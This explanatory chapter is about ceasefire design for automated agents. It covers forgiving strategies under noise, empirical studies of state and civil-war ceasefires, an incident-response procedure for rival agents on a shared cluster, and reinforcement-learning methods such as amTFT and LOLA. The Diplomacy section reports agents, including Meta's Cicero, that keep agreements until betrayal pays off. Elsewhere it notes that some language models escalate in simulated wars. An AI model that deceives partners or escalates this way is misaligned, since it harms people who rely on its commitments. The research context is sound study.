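When both sides forgive a third of attacks, an accident leads to two retaliations on average, and only about 2% of accidents lead to ten or more. With a 1% error rate, each side averages 2.97 points per round. Forgiveness should be random, or at least hard to predict, because an opponent that knew an agent would forgive every third attack could save its attacks for those occasions.

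*Contrite tit-for-tat* keeps track of who was at fault. An agent that attacks by mistake accepts one retaliation without replying, and then both sides hold fire, so the exchange ends quickly. An opponent has little to exploit, because an agent that fakes an accident gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 in each round.

The contrite rule works only if both sides agree on what happened. Suppose A did nothing, but B's monitoring wrongly reports an attack. B retaliates, and A retaliates against what it sees as an unprovoked attack. Each side treats its own retaliation as justified, so they keep retaliating in turn. Generous tit-for-tat copes with this kind of error because it does not depend on either side admitting fault.

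*Win-stay, lose-shift*, also called Pavlov, does not depend on who was at fault. An agent repeats its last move if it scored 3 or 5 and switches if it scored 0 or 1. After A's accidental attack, A attacks again because it scored 5, and B switches to attacking because it scored 0. Both then score 1, so both switch back to holding fire.

| Rule both sides follow | After one accidental attack | Total loss to both sides |
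|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | Fighting without end | 4 per period after the first |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating attacks until the next error | 1 per period |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Two retaliations on average | 3 on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One period of mutual fighting | 5 |

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the three repairs in tournaments with random errors and in simulations where rules that scored well became more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly without being open to exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

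A contrite agent repairs its own accidents but not those of an ordinary tit-for-tat opponent. If the opponent, B, attacks by accident and the contrite agent, A, retaliates, B copies the retaliation and the two begin taking turns attacking. A generous agent can end this cycle whoever made the mistake. Win-stay, lose-shift has a worse problem, because it keeps switching back to holding fire against an opponent that always attacks. The attacker's payoffs alternate between 5 and 1. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, they are worth about 31 in total, slightly more than the 30 it would get from peace.

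A designer can combine the first two repairs by having an agent admit its own mistakes and forgive some of the other side's. Agents can also learn such rules by trial and error, but a designer who writes the rule by hand knows in advance what the agent will do after an accident.

### Retaliating only when the evidence is strong

In the cases so far, each side has seen either an attack or a pause, even if it sometimes mistook one for the other. Often the evidence only makes an attack more or less likely. On the shared cluster where two companies' agents run their jobs, jobs disappear because of disk failures and cleanup scripts as well as attacks.

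Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same difficulty in cartels. Members agree to produce less to keep the price high, but they cannot observe each other's output, so a low price may mean that someone cheated or only that demand was weak. In their model, the firms cooperate until the price falls below a set limit, then compete for a fixed time, then cooperate again. No firm cheats in equilibrium, but price wars still break out when demand is low. The firms must carry out these price wars even though they all expect that nobody cheated, because excusing low prices would make cheating profitable.

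A ceasefire can use a limit too. Suppose the cluster's operator publishes an hourly count of jobs that vanished without explanation. The count averages 2 when both sides hold fire and 8 when one attacks, with random variation around each average. If the count reaches the limit, both sides fight for a set number of hours and then stop. The table shows how long the fighting must last to deter an attack when each hour is one period and δ is 0.9.

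| Limit | False alarms per peaceful hour | Share of attacks missed in an hour | Hours of fighting needed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 4% | 2 | 2.61 |
| 6 | 1.7% | 19% | 2 | 2.94 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 45% | 3 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 72% | 5 | 3.00 |
| 13 | Almost none | 94% | No length is enough | – |

With a low limit, the sides catch nearly every attack but start many pointless fights. Raising the limit does little harm at first, because a slightly longer punishment makes up for the missed attacks and the sides rarely have to carry it out. If the limit is too high, they miss so many attacks that even the threat of permanent fighting would not deter anyone.

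The table makes high limits look better than they are because its figures are based on an attacker that always deletes six jobs an hour. A more careful B could delete two. If that gave B a third of the usual gain, B would benefit overall under a limit of 6 or 8, but not under a limit of 4.

Adding up the counts over a longer time exposes small, steady violations. Over 12 hours, the expected total is 24 without the extra deletions and 48 with them, and a limit of 35 gives the wrong answer about 2% of the time in each case. Waiting 12 hours is just fast enough because, by the same reasoning as before, permanent retaliation can deter an attacker with this smaller gain if the delay is at most 13 periods. An agent should therefore run two tests, a quick one with a high limit for large attacks and a slow one for small attacks that add up.

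The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they know when a price war starts and why. Fighting agents may lack such a shared signal. If only A could see the count, its retaliation would look to B like an unprovoked attack. A shared log is therefore worth having even if it is no more accurate than A's own.

### Which provisions have made peace last

The models support arrangements that make an attack less profitable, define violations clearly and keep accidents from spreading. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna tested whether such arrangements work between states. She followed 48 ceasefires in international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997, counting each pair of opponents separately. War resumed after 21 of them.

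She scored each agreement from 0 to 10 by adding up its provisions, such as a demilitarized zone or a peacekeeping force. She then estimated how the score affected the risk of another war at any given time, controlling for factors such as whether one side had won decisively and how often the two sides had fought before. Each additional point was associated with a risk about 20% lower. Compared with weak agreements, moderately strong ones cut the risk by 57% and strong ones by more than 80%.

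The provisions varied a good deal in how well they seemed to work.

| Provision | Association with renewed war |
|---|---|
| Demilitarized zone at least 2 km wide along the whole line | About 90% lower risk |
| Explicit guarantee by an outside state | No war resumed |
| Joint commission of both sides to settle disputes | Much lower risk |
| New peacekeeping mission | Much lower risk |
| More specific terms | Lower risk |
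| Troop withdrawal, formal signature, hotlines and similar measures | Unclear |
| Arms control, or promises to control irregular forces | No benefit |
| Continuing outside mediation | Higher risk |

The estimates for single provisions are rough because agreements with one strong provision usually had several, and Fortna's 48 cases were too few to test them all together. Many of the cases also come from the Arab-Israeli conflict.

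A wide buffer zone makes a surprise attack harder and keeps nervous soldiers from shooting at each other by accident. Exact terms help prevent small violations. After each war between India and Pakistan, both armies tried to edge forward until the ceasefire line was marked. In the early 1980s the two countries fought on the Siachen Glacier, which the agreed line had never reached.

Many ceasefire agreements declared each side responsible for attacks from its own territory, but these declarations did not make governments restrain irregular fighters. In many cases the government was using these supposedly rogue fighters to attack covertly. A company that blames every incident on a faulty sub-agent could likewise be using the sub-agent to attack covertly, so its ceasefire agreement should require it to pay for the damage whether or not it meant to cause it.

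Peacekeepers lost their effect once a war had shown that they could be ignored. More than half of the failures under peacekeeping involved missions that had arrived long before the ceasefire. The UN force in Cyprus, which arrived in 1964 to separate Greek and Turkish Cypriots, could not stop Turkey's military action in 1974. For the same reason, a monitoring program that raised no alerts during the last round of attacks is a poor choice to monitor the next ceasefire.

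### Civil-war ceasefires

Ceasefires are far more numerous in civil wars. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, built the Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset, which covers 109 conflicts in 66 countries, with an average of about 20 ceasefires per conflict. Most of these ceasefires therefore did not end the war, and a designer should expect an agent to need several attempts.

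Many ceasefires were not meant to end the conflict. The parties named a peaceful resolution as a purpose in nearly 70% of cases, according to the ETH Board's *Why conflict parties cease fighting*, but parties often use ceasefires for aims that are incompatible with it. A failed ceasefire is therefore hard to interpret. A holiday truce that ends on schedule has succeeded, and a truce that one side used to rearm may have held perfectly until that side was ready.

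Compliance provisions seem to help in civil wars too. Among written ceasefires from 1990 to 2019, those with ways to check or enforce compliance suspended violence for longer than those that only committed the parties to stop fighting. Those that also addressed demobilization and the dispute itself lasted longest. But monitoring alone has limits. International monitors in Ukraine had published at least 2,887 reports by March 2022, when they suspended their work after Russia's full-scale invasion.

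The number of armed groups also matters. In *Muddying the Waters*, Braithwaite and Butcher (2023) studied African states from 1990 to 2015 and found that ceasefires collapsed sooner when more organizations actively opposed the government, and when those organizations were more ideologically divided and less centralized. Part of the reason may be that more groups create more chances for an accident. If each of 20 agents independently has a 1% chance of an accidental attack in a given period, there will be at least one incident in about 18% of periods, so a rule for tolerating incidents that works for two agents may be far too strict for 20.

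Warring parties rarely respond to a violation with permanent retaliation. PRIO's *Does ‘ceasefire’ still have any real meaning?* suggests two reasons why neither side will declare a much-violated ceasefire over. Whoever does so takes the blame for restarting the war, and violence is usually still lower than before the ceasefire, so the weaker side in particular has a lot to lose. An agent that treated the first confirmed violation as the end of the agreement would often abandon a ceasefire that was still reducing violence.

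### Did the agreements cause the peace?

Strong agreements may last because the sides willing to sign them already want peace. This alone could explain a large difference in how often war resumes. Suppose 50 pairs of opponents want peace and have a 10% chance of returning to war, while another 50 do not and have a 70% chance. If 40 of the willing pairs and 10 of the unwilling ones sign strong agreements, and the rest sign weak ones, war will resume after 22% of the strong agreements and 58% of the weak ones, even if the agreements have no effect.

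Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states often comply with treaties because they chose ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway.

Fortna used controls to address this objection, and the estimated benefit of strong agreements remained. But nobody can measure in advance how much two governments want peace, so no control removes the problem completely. She replied that a side shows its intentions partly by accepting provisions that would put it at a disadvantage if it attacked later, and that this is one of the ways an agreement helps. Her reply is reasonable for demilitarized zones but weaker for provisions that demand little, since a side planning to attack can accept those too.

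Selection can also make strong agreements look less effective than they are, because belligerents seem to put more work into an agreement when they expect peace to be difficult. Mediation probably looks harmful for a similar reason, if mediators stay where trouble is likely.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that strong agreements can help but put more weight on whether the terms still match what each side expects from fighting. If they don't, a side has a reason to reopen them by force. Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires brought about by outside pressure were more likely to fail, and that peace lasted longer after wars in which battles had consistently favored one side. Both findings agree with Min's on when talks succeed.

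Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022) argue in *Costs and Cover* that parties are more likely to accept a ceasefire when the fighting is harming them most, for instance when violence is intense. Unusually intense violence is likely to fall the next month even without a ceasefire, so a simple before-and-after comparison will overstate the ceasefire's effect.

The evidence still supports including the provisions that did best. Buffer zones, joint commissions and exact terms are a small burden compared with a war, and the theory gives independent reasons to expect them to work. Designers of automated agents can also assign provisions at random in simulated conflicts and count how often the fighting resumes, an experiment historians cannot run.

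### A procedure for incidents

Suppose Company A's agent and Company B's agent, B-7, are keeping their 24-hour ceasefire on the shared cluster. Each period lasts ten minutes and δ is 0.9, so A has at most an hour to respond to a hidden attack. At 02:10, twelve of A's jobs disappear, and the operator's log shows that B-7's account deleted them.

**Report.** At 02:11, A's agent restores the jobs from backup and blocks further deletions if it can. It sends B-7 and the operator a signed report listing the jobs, the time, the evidence and the damage. It does not retaliate yet. If B-7 discovers the error first, it should send the same kind of report, because an early admission is better evidence of an accident than an admission made after an accusation.

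**Query.** B-7 has until 02:30 to answer the report's request for an explanation. In the meantime, A's agent can consult the record. Suppose an agent like B-7 has a 1% chance of attacking by accident in any period and a 0.1% chance of starting a deliberate attack. A single attack is then about 91% likely to be an accident. If a second attack follows in the next period, the chance that both were accidents is only about 9%, because two accidents in a row are unlikely and a deliberate attacker would probably continue.

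This reasoning fails for software faults, which repeat as reliably as planned actions. The Wikipedia bot CyberBot II damaged references while its edit summaries described repairs, so it would have looked like a determined attacker. A's agent should therefore ask for something it can check, such as the command that deleted the jobs and proof that B-7 has disabled it. If B-7 denies the attack, the operator uses the log to decide.

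If B-7 admits the mistake, stops the faulty script and pays for the damage, A's agent does nothing more. If B-7 does not answer, or the deletions continue, A responds by 02:40. The response should be proportionate, and the rule for sizing a deposit can also set its size. If the deletions freed computing time worth 200 credits and the operator detects 80% of such attacks, B has to lose more than 250 credits for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

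A could pause some of B's jobs until B has lost 260. A pause is better than a deletion because A can reverse it if the accusation turns out to be wrong. The ceasefire agreement has to permit this response explicitly, because it otherwise bans pausing the other side's jobs. It also has to forbid B to retaliate, which, like the contrite rule, keeps the two sides from retaliating back and forth. The agreement should also set a maximum response, especially if a language model chooses the response, because some models escalate in simulated wars.

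**Return to restraint.** The response has a stated end time, when A's agent resumes B's jobs without waiting for an apology or a new agreement. The end time is fixed because the two sides may never agree on who was at fault. If B-7 attacks again, A's agent repeats the procedure with a larger response, up to the maximum.

Small incidents stay on record after they close so that the slower test can detect a pattern. After a third incident in a day, both agents notify their principals and continue to hold fire while they wait. The cause may be a cleanup script that neither agent has permission to change.

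## Reinforcement learners that punish and then return to cooperation

The incident procedure depends on a log that records each deletion as a separate event, but in many conflicts no single action counts as an attack. A program can crowd another off a shared server with thousands of ordinary requests, and ships can blockade a harbor by sailing and stopping. Rules for such cases are hard to write by hand, so researchers have turned to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to obtain more reward.

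### Attack as a pattern of behavior

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games that have the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma but no moves labeled "attack" or "hold fire." In one, Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each on a grid. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

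A single shot is weak evidence of a player's policy, so Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often a player fired while both were in the game. Their definition of a sequential social dilemma uses two cutoffs. A policy counts as cooperation if it scores below the lower cutoff, defection if it scores above the higher one, and neither if it falls in between. The researcher has to choose both cutoffs, and two sides negotiating a ceasefire in such a game would have to agree on similar ones.

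The agents became more aggressive when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Surprisingly, more patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, also fired more, although patience supports restraint in the repeated game. Shooting a rival brings a reward only later, when the shooter can collect apples undisturbed, so a patient agent values it more. Patience supports restraint only if an attacker has reason to fear retaliation, and these agents chose their actions from the current picture of the grid, so they could not retaliate for an earlier attack. Each was also a naive learner, meaning that it trained for its own reward as if the other agents were a fixed part of the world.

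### An agent that keeps accounts

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to games like these. They first showed that agents are unlikely to learn it through ordinary training. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, they let agents remember the previous round and started them as if both had just cooperated. The agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move whatever the other agent did. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore trained peaceful and hostile behavior separately and wrote the rule for switching between them by hand.

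The agent trains against a copy of itself twice. In one run each copy gets only its own reward, which produces a selfish policy for each side. In the other, each copy gets the sum of both rewards, which produces a cooperative policy for each side. The agent then meets an unknown partner and plays one long game, as follows:

1. It begins with its cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's actions, it checks what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place. If the partner did the same, there is nothing to record.
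3. If the partner did something else, the agent simulates many copies of the game. Half start with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both sides cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its *debit*, an estimate of what it gained by departing from cooperation.
4. The agent adds the debit to a running total and keeps cooperating until the total passes a limit, *T*.
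5. It then uses simulations to find a punishment long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
6. It plays the selfish policy for that many periods, *k*, resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation.

To state step 5 exactly, let *V*<sub>C</sub> be the partner's expected future reward if both sides cooperate from now on, and *V*<sub>*k*</sub> its expected future reward if both play selfishly for *k* periods and then cooperate. If the partner's debit is *d*, the punishment must satisfy

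*V*<sub>C</sub> − *V*<sub>*k*</sub> > α*d*,

where α is a safety margin greater than 1. In the repeated game, one attack gives B a debit of 2, and each period of mutual fighting costs B 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 1.5, the punishment has to cost more than 3. One period costs 2 and two cost 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, so the agent fights for two periods. With α = 2 it would fight for three.

Lerer and Peysakhovich called this strategy approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. Unlike ordinary tit-for-tat, which resumes cooperation only after the other side holds fire, amTFT goes back to cooperation after *k* periods whatever the partner has been doing.

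#### What the algorithm guarantees

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a partner can do no better than cooperate whenever this agent is cooperating, even if the partner knows exactly how the agent works. The main condition is that, from any position in the game, endless selfish play would leave the partner worse off by more than *d*\*/δ, where *d*\* is the most it could gain from a single departure.

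In the repeated game this becomes 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, or δ > 0.5. Permanent retaliation has the same threshold, so amTFT can deter the same opponents, usually with far less fighting.

The proof also assumes that the agent can calculate every value without error, which requires knowing the partner's rewards. It assumes that the partner cannot find a better reply to the punishment than the selfish policy, because otherwise the partner might profit despite being punished. Finally, it assumes that there is only one way to divide the gains from cooperation.

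An opponent that always attacks will exploit amTFT each time the agent returns to cooperation. With two-period punishments, the opponent's payoffs in the repeated game cycle through 5, 1 and 1. At δ = 0.9, their discounted total is about 25, less than the 30 it would get from peace. The agent's payoffs cycle through 0, 1 and 1, so testing for peace gives it 1 less every three periods than fighting all the time would. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggested raising α after each punishment, which would make the tests rarer.

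### Coins and Pong

In the game Coins, two players move around a five-by-five board where coins in two colors appear. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Selfish training produced agents that took every coin, and cooperative training produced agents that took only their own color.

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with these two policies and with a "Grim" agent, which turns selfish forever the first time its partner's action differs from what the cooperative policy would do. The table shows average scores over 1,000 games for each pairing.

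| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish partner | Partner's score if it cooperates | Partner's score if it is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |

Partners did better by cooperating only when they played with amTFT. amTFT lost some points to selfish partners, but far fewer than an agent that always cooperated.

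The second test used the game Pong, which the agents learned from the images on the screen. When one player scored, that player gained 1 and the other lost 2, so the best joint result was for nobody to score, and cooperative agents learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. Two amTFT agents averaged −2 each, close to the −1 of two cooperative agents and better than the −7 of two selfish ones.

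#### Why Grim failed

Two Grim agents did no better than two selfish ones, even though both were designed to cooperate until the other defected. A player can often reach a coin by several equally good routes. If the cooperative policy would have gone up and then right, Grim treats a partner that goes right and then up as a defector. Even if only 1% of a partner's moves were harmless differences like this, the chance of getting through 500 moves without one would be less than 1%.

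amTFT avoids most of these false alarms because it judges an action by what the partner gained from it. Both routes lead to the same coin, so the debit is about zero. A similar test would have helped with the Wikipedia bots, whose reverts looked hostile as actions but usually gained nobody anything at another's expense.

The debit counts what the partner gained, not what the agent lost, so a partner that destroyed the agent's work without profiting from it would incur no debit. The simulations also run for a limited number of turns, so they would miss an attack that benefited the partner only after that. Small errors accumulate too. If the agent overestimated its partner's gain by 0.01 per move, the total would be 5 too high after 500 moves. A higher limit *T* makes the agent less sensitive to such errors but lets the partner take more before the agent punishes it.

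### Disagreement about what counts as cooperation

amTFT treats the highest combined reward as the cooperative outcome, which works well in Coins because the two players are in the same position. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, examined games where they are not. In one, the two players must choose the same option to get anything. The first option pays 4 to one player and 1 to the other, while the second pays 2 to each. The first has the higher total, and the second is better for whoever would otherwise come off worse.

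Suppose A's designers trained it to maximize the total payoff, and B's designers trained it to protect the worse-off player. Each agent cooperates by its own standard but sees the other as defecting. Punishment can't fix this, because neither is trying to cheat. Stastny and colleagues found that cooperative learning algorithms, including a version of amTFT, often failed in such games when their ideas of a fair outcome differed.

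They then gave agents several acceptable standards of fairness and had them look for one in common, which increased cooperation significantly. But an agent that accepts many standards is easier to exploit, because its opponent can insist on the one that most favors the opponent. Two sides that both want a ceasefire could have similar trouble agreeing on where the ceasefire line runs, so they should settle this before either agent starts counting violations.

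### Breaking agreements in Diplomacy

Agents that can negotiate can settle such questions in advance. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players use armies and fleets to compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their word.

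The researchers started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, and added a way to make agreements for the next turn. Two players could agree to a peace contract, under which neither may move into a province the other occupies, enter a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so. An agent proposed peace if simulations of the next turn showed that the contract would improve its own chance of winning, and the contract took effect if both players proposed it. Two players could also agree on exactly what each would do.

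When agreements were binding, agents that could make peace contracts won up to 56% more often than agents that couldn't communicate, and agents that could agree on exact joint moves won up to 2.5 times as often. Kramár and colleagues then removed the enforcement and introduced "deviators," which accepted agreements and broke them whenever that looked better. The more sophisticated deviators assumed that their partners would keep their promises and chose the best move against them. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

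#### Shunning and sanctions

Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement with them, which reduced the deviators' advantage. Others imposed sanctions after a betrayal by choosing moves that maximized their own chance of winning minus the deviator's, so they would accept a lower chance of winning if the deviator's chance fell by more. When most players imposed sanctions, deviators won less often than the agents they betrayed.

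The researchers then looked for the best way to cheat a group of six sanctioning agents. They gave a deviator two thresholds, one for how much it would gain from a betrayal and one for how strongly the others could still retaliate, and tuned both so that it would win as often as possible. The resulting agent kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its agreements on exact moves, and won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often than the sanctioning agents, respectively.

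Those percentages overstate how trustworthy the agent was. Each contract lasted one turn, so a player could keep dozens and break the one that mattered. In games where the agent broke a peace contract, it did so on average in turn 82 of 101, and it won 53% of those games, compared with about 14% for each of seven equal players. It waited until it was strong and the others could do little in response. A long record of keeping short truces is therefore weak evidence of how an opponent will behave once it can win.

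The sanctions also lasted for the rest of the game, with no way back to cooperation. This suits Diplomacy better than most conflicts, because the game ends and the players are ultimately competing to win it. Sanctions also set back the agent that imposes them, so agents that kept learning might stop using them. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary for general readers, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggested that repeated play or tracking reputations might be needed to stop cooperation from eroding.

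Training an agent to be honest may not be enough either. *AI Deception* (2023) examines games played by Cicero, a Diplomacy agent from Meta that negotiated with people. Its developers said they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful," but in those games it broke agreements when an alliance no longer helped it win.

### Punishing less when punishment fails

An agent that keeps retaliating against an opponent that never changes loses a lot of its own reward. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes the agent punish such an opponent less. The agent first learns to predict which of the opponent's possible actions would reduce its own reward most, and treats those as defection. It can then give up some of its reward to fine the opponent, with larger fines for more harmful actions. If fines in earlier stretches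 of the game did not reduce defection, the agent imposes them less often.

In a version of Coins, agents using this method earned a combined reward of 24.6, compared with almost nothing when an untrained detector replaced the trained one. The ability to reduce fines made hardly any difference when the agents played copies of themselves, because the copies soon stopped defecting. It helped against programs that always defected, because the agent gradually stopped fining them and no longer lost reward by doing so.

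Cutting back on punishment is the opposite of Lerer and Peysakhovich's suggestion to punish repeat offenders more. Which is better depends on whether the opponent can learn. Cutting back saves resources against a program that can't change, but a patient opponent could ignore the first few punishments and then face lighter punishment for later attacks. An agent that gives up on punishment still needs to protect itself another way, such as by moving its backups. The detector would also need adjusting for a ceasefire, because it counts whatever hurts the agent most as defection and so might classify an opponent's repairs to its own defenses as an attack.

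### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

amTFT requires the opponent's reward, which a real opponent is unlikely to reveal. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta et al., 2026) presents a newer method without this requirement, in which the agent estimates its partner's interests from what its own would be in the partner's place.

The method uses a Q-function, a learned estimate of the long-term reward an agent can expect from a pair of actions, its own and its partner's. The agent also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It evaluates the Q-function twice, once normally and once with the two sides' actions swapped. The swapped value estimates the partner's long-term reward, assuming the partner has the same reward function the agent would have in its position.

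The agent adds the swapped value, multiplied by a weight, to its own value when choosing a cooperative action, and subtracts it when choosing a hostile one. The table applies this rule to a single period of the repeated game, with a weight of 1, and ignores later periods.

| A's action | B's predicted action | A's own value | Swapped value | Cooperative score | Hostile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
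| Hold fire | Hold fire | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack | Hold fire | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Hold fire | Attack | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Attack | Attack | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative score favors holding fire even if B attacks every time, so an agent that used only this score would be easy to exploit. Morri and colleagues confirmed this by pairing such an agent with a learner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a prisoner's dilemma similar to the repeated game, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 per round and the PPO learner 3.7.

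The full method therefore switches between the two policies, much as amTFT does. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's actions leave it than cooperation would have. In the repeated game, each attack on an agent that is holding fire would add 3. When the total passes a limit, the agent plays its hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, resets the total and returns to cooperation. The total never falls below zero, so a partner can't build up credit for later attacks by behaving well.

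Because the total measures the agent's own losses, it also detects attacks from which the partner gains nothing. But the designer sets the length of the punishment in advance instead of calculating it from the partner's gain, so the partner may still gain more from an attack than it loses from the punishment.

#### A partner that would otherwise defect

Morri and colleagues tested the full method against PPO learners in three repeated games. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting together, but one that hunts alone loses. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The table shows both players' combined reward per round at the end of training. The new agent either had trained beforehand or was still learning alongside its partner.

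| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO learner with pretrained agent | PPO learner with agent still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two PPO learners ended up always defecting against each other, but a PPO learner paired with the new agent learned to cooperate almost perfectly. When the learner defected, the agent retaliated for a while and then offered cooperation again, so over many rounds the learner could discover that cooperation brought higher rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich had found something similar in Coins, where an untrained selfish learner learned to cooperate with amTFT but to exploit an agent that always cooperated. In both cases the partner changed because it was still learning, whereas a fixed program that always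 attacked would have kept attacking.

Results were weaker in CleanUp-Lite, a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river and players can "zap" each other out of action for five rounds. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14. A PPO learner earned a combined 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the agent that always cooperated, but results varied so much between runs that these differences may be due to chance. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when cooperative agents played each other. Retaliation did little good here because the main difficulty was dividing the work.

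The swapped estimate also requires both sides to have the same actions and similar interests. The method still worked when Morri and colleagues changed one player's payoffs but kept them in the same order. An agent defending a hospital's network could not judge an extortionist's interests by how it would value the same outcome, because the two have different goals and can take different actions. So far the method handles only two players.

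### Starting in the middle of a fight

Most of these agents begin at peace. amTFT starts with its cooperative policy, and the Diplomacy agents that impose sanctions trust everyone until someone breaks an agreement. The PPO learners come closest to an opponent that is already fighting, but they start untrained, with no forces to protect and no past attacks to retaliate for. For a harder test, researchers could take two agents that have already learned to shoot each other in Gathering, replace one with an agent that punishes and forgives, and see whether the shooting stops.

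Returning to cooperation after a fixed time is useful in an ongoing fight. Two tit-for-tat agents that are both attacking will never stop, because each waits for the other to stop first. An amTFT agent stops on its own from time to time. In the repeated game, each attempt lowers its payoff by only 1 if the other side attacks, but the loss would be far greater if a single surprise attack could cripple it.

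Even two amTFT agents can fail to make peace, for example when both punish any attack with two periods of fighting and A's punishment ends one period before B's.

| Period | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks | Attacks |
| 2 | Holds fire | Attacks |
| 3 | Attacks | Holds fire |
| 4 | Attacks | Attacks |
| 5 | Holds fire | Attacks |

In period 2, A holds fire, sees B's last punishing attack and counts it as a new offense. In period 3, B holds fire and makes the same mistake about A's response. The pattern repeats every three periods, so both sides keep trying to stop but never in the same period. Each side's payoff averages 2 per period instead of 3. Lerer and Peysakhovich's proof still holds, because it concerns a partner that chooses its best reply, whereas B mistakes a punishment for an attack.

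The two sides could stop fighting if A, having stopped its own attacks, tolerated one more from B. B would finish its punishment in period 2, and both would hold fire in period 3. The same tolerance would end a fight with a tit-for-tat opponent, which needs one period to copy A's restraint. Tolerating one attack would not be enough if the punishments ended several periods apart. It is therefore safer for each agent to announce when its punishment will end, as the incident procedure requires, or for both to agree on a common time to stop.

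An agent's memory of the fight can also keep it from returning to cooperation. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), a collection of test environments for mixed-motive games, uses a model of trust that gives bad acts three times the weight of good ones. If trust added up this way, an opponent that had attacked in 100 periods would need 300 periods of restraint to offset those attacks. That caution makes sense for an agent protecting an existing peace, but an agent trying to end a war should start a new record of its opponent's behavior when the ceasefire begins and use the old one only to decide how much to risk.

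## Training against opponents that learn to exploit

The amTFT agents in the previous section retaliate and forgive because their designers wrote the rule for switching between war and peace. An opponent may still be learning, and what it learns depends partly on how the agent treats it. A naive learner does not account for this influence when it trains, and two naive learners usually end up fighting.

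In the repeated game, suppose both sides, A and B, have just started training and act at random. B's moves don't yet depend on A's, so attacking earns A a higher reward whatever B does. Each update therefore makes A more likely to attack, and the same happens to B. Soon neither side holds fire often enough for the other to learn that peace earns a higher reward.

An agent trained to hold fire whatever happens does even worse, because this training in effect teaches its opponents to attack it. An opponent gets a higher reward for attacking than for restraint and faces no later consequences, so it learns by trial and error to attack every time.

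Suppose instead that A holds fire with probability *r* after B has shown restraint and with probability *g* after B has attacked. One period of restraint lowers B's immediate payoff by at most 2, but raises the chance that A holds fire in the next period by *r* − *g*. B's payoff is at least 3 higher when A holds fire, so with a discount factor of 0.9, B gains from restraint if 2.7(*r* − *g*) is more than 2, or *r* − *g* is above about 0.74. A can reverse the direction of B's learning by widening this gap.

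### LOLA

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a training method that accounts for how an agent's actions change what its opponent learns. It began a line of research on such methods, known as opponent shaping.

Let θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> be the parameters of the two policies, the numbers that training adjusts, and let *V*<sub>A</sub> be A's expected total reward. A naive learner adjusts θ<sub>A</sub> to increase *V*<sub>A</sub>(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>). A LOLA agent adjusts it to increase

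*V*<sub>A</sub>(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub> + Δθ<sub>B</sub>),

where Δθ<sub>B</sub> is the next step B would take as a naive learner. That step depends on how A behaves, so A can choose its policy partly to steer it.

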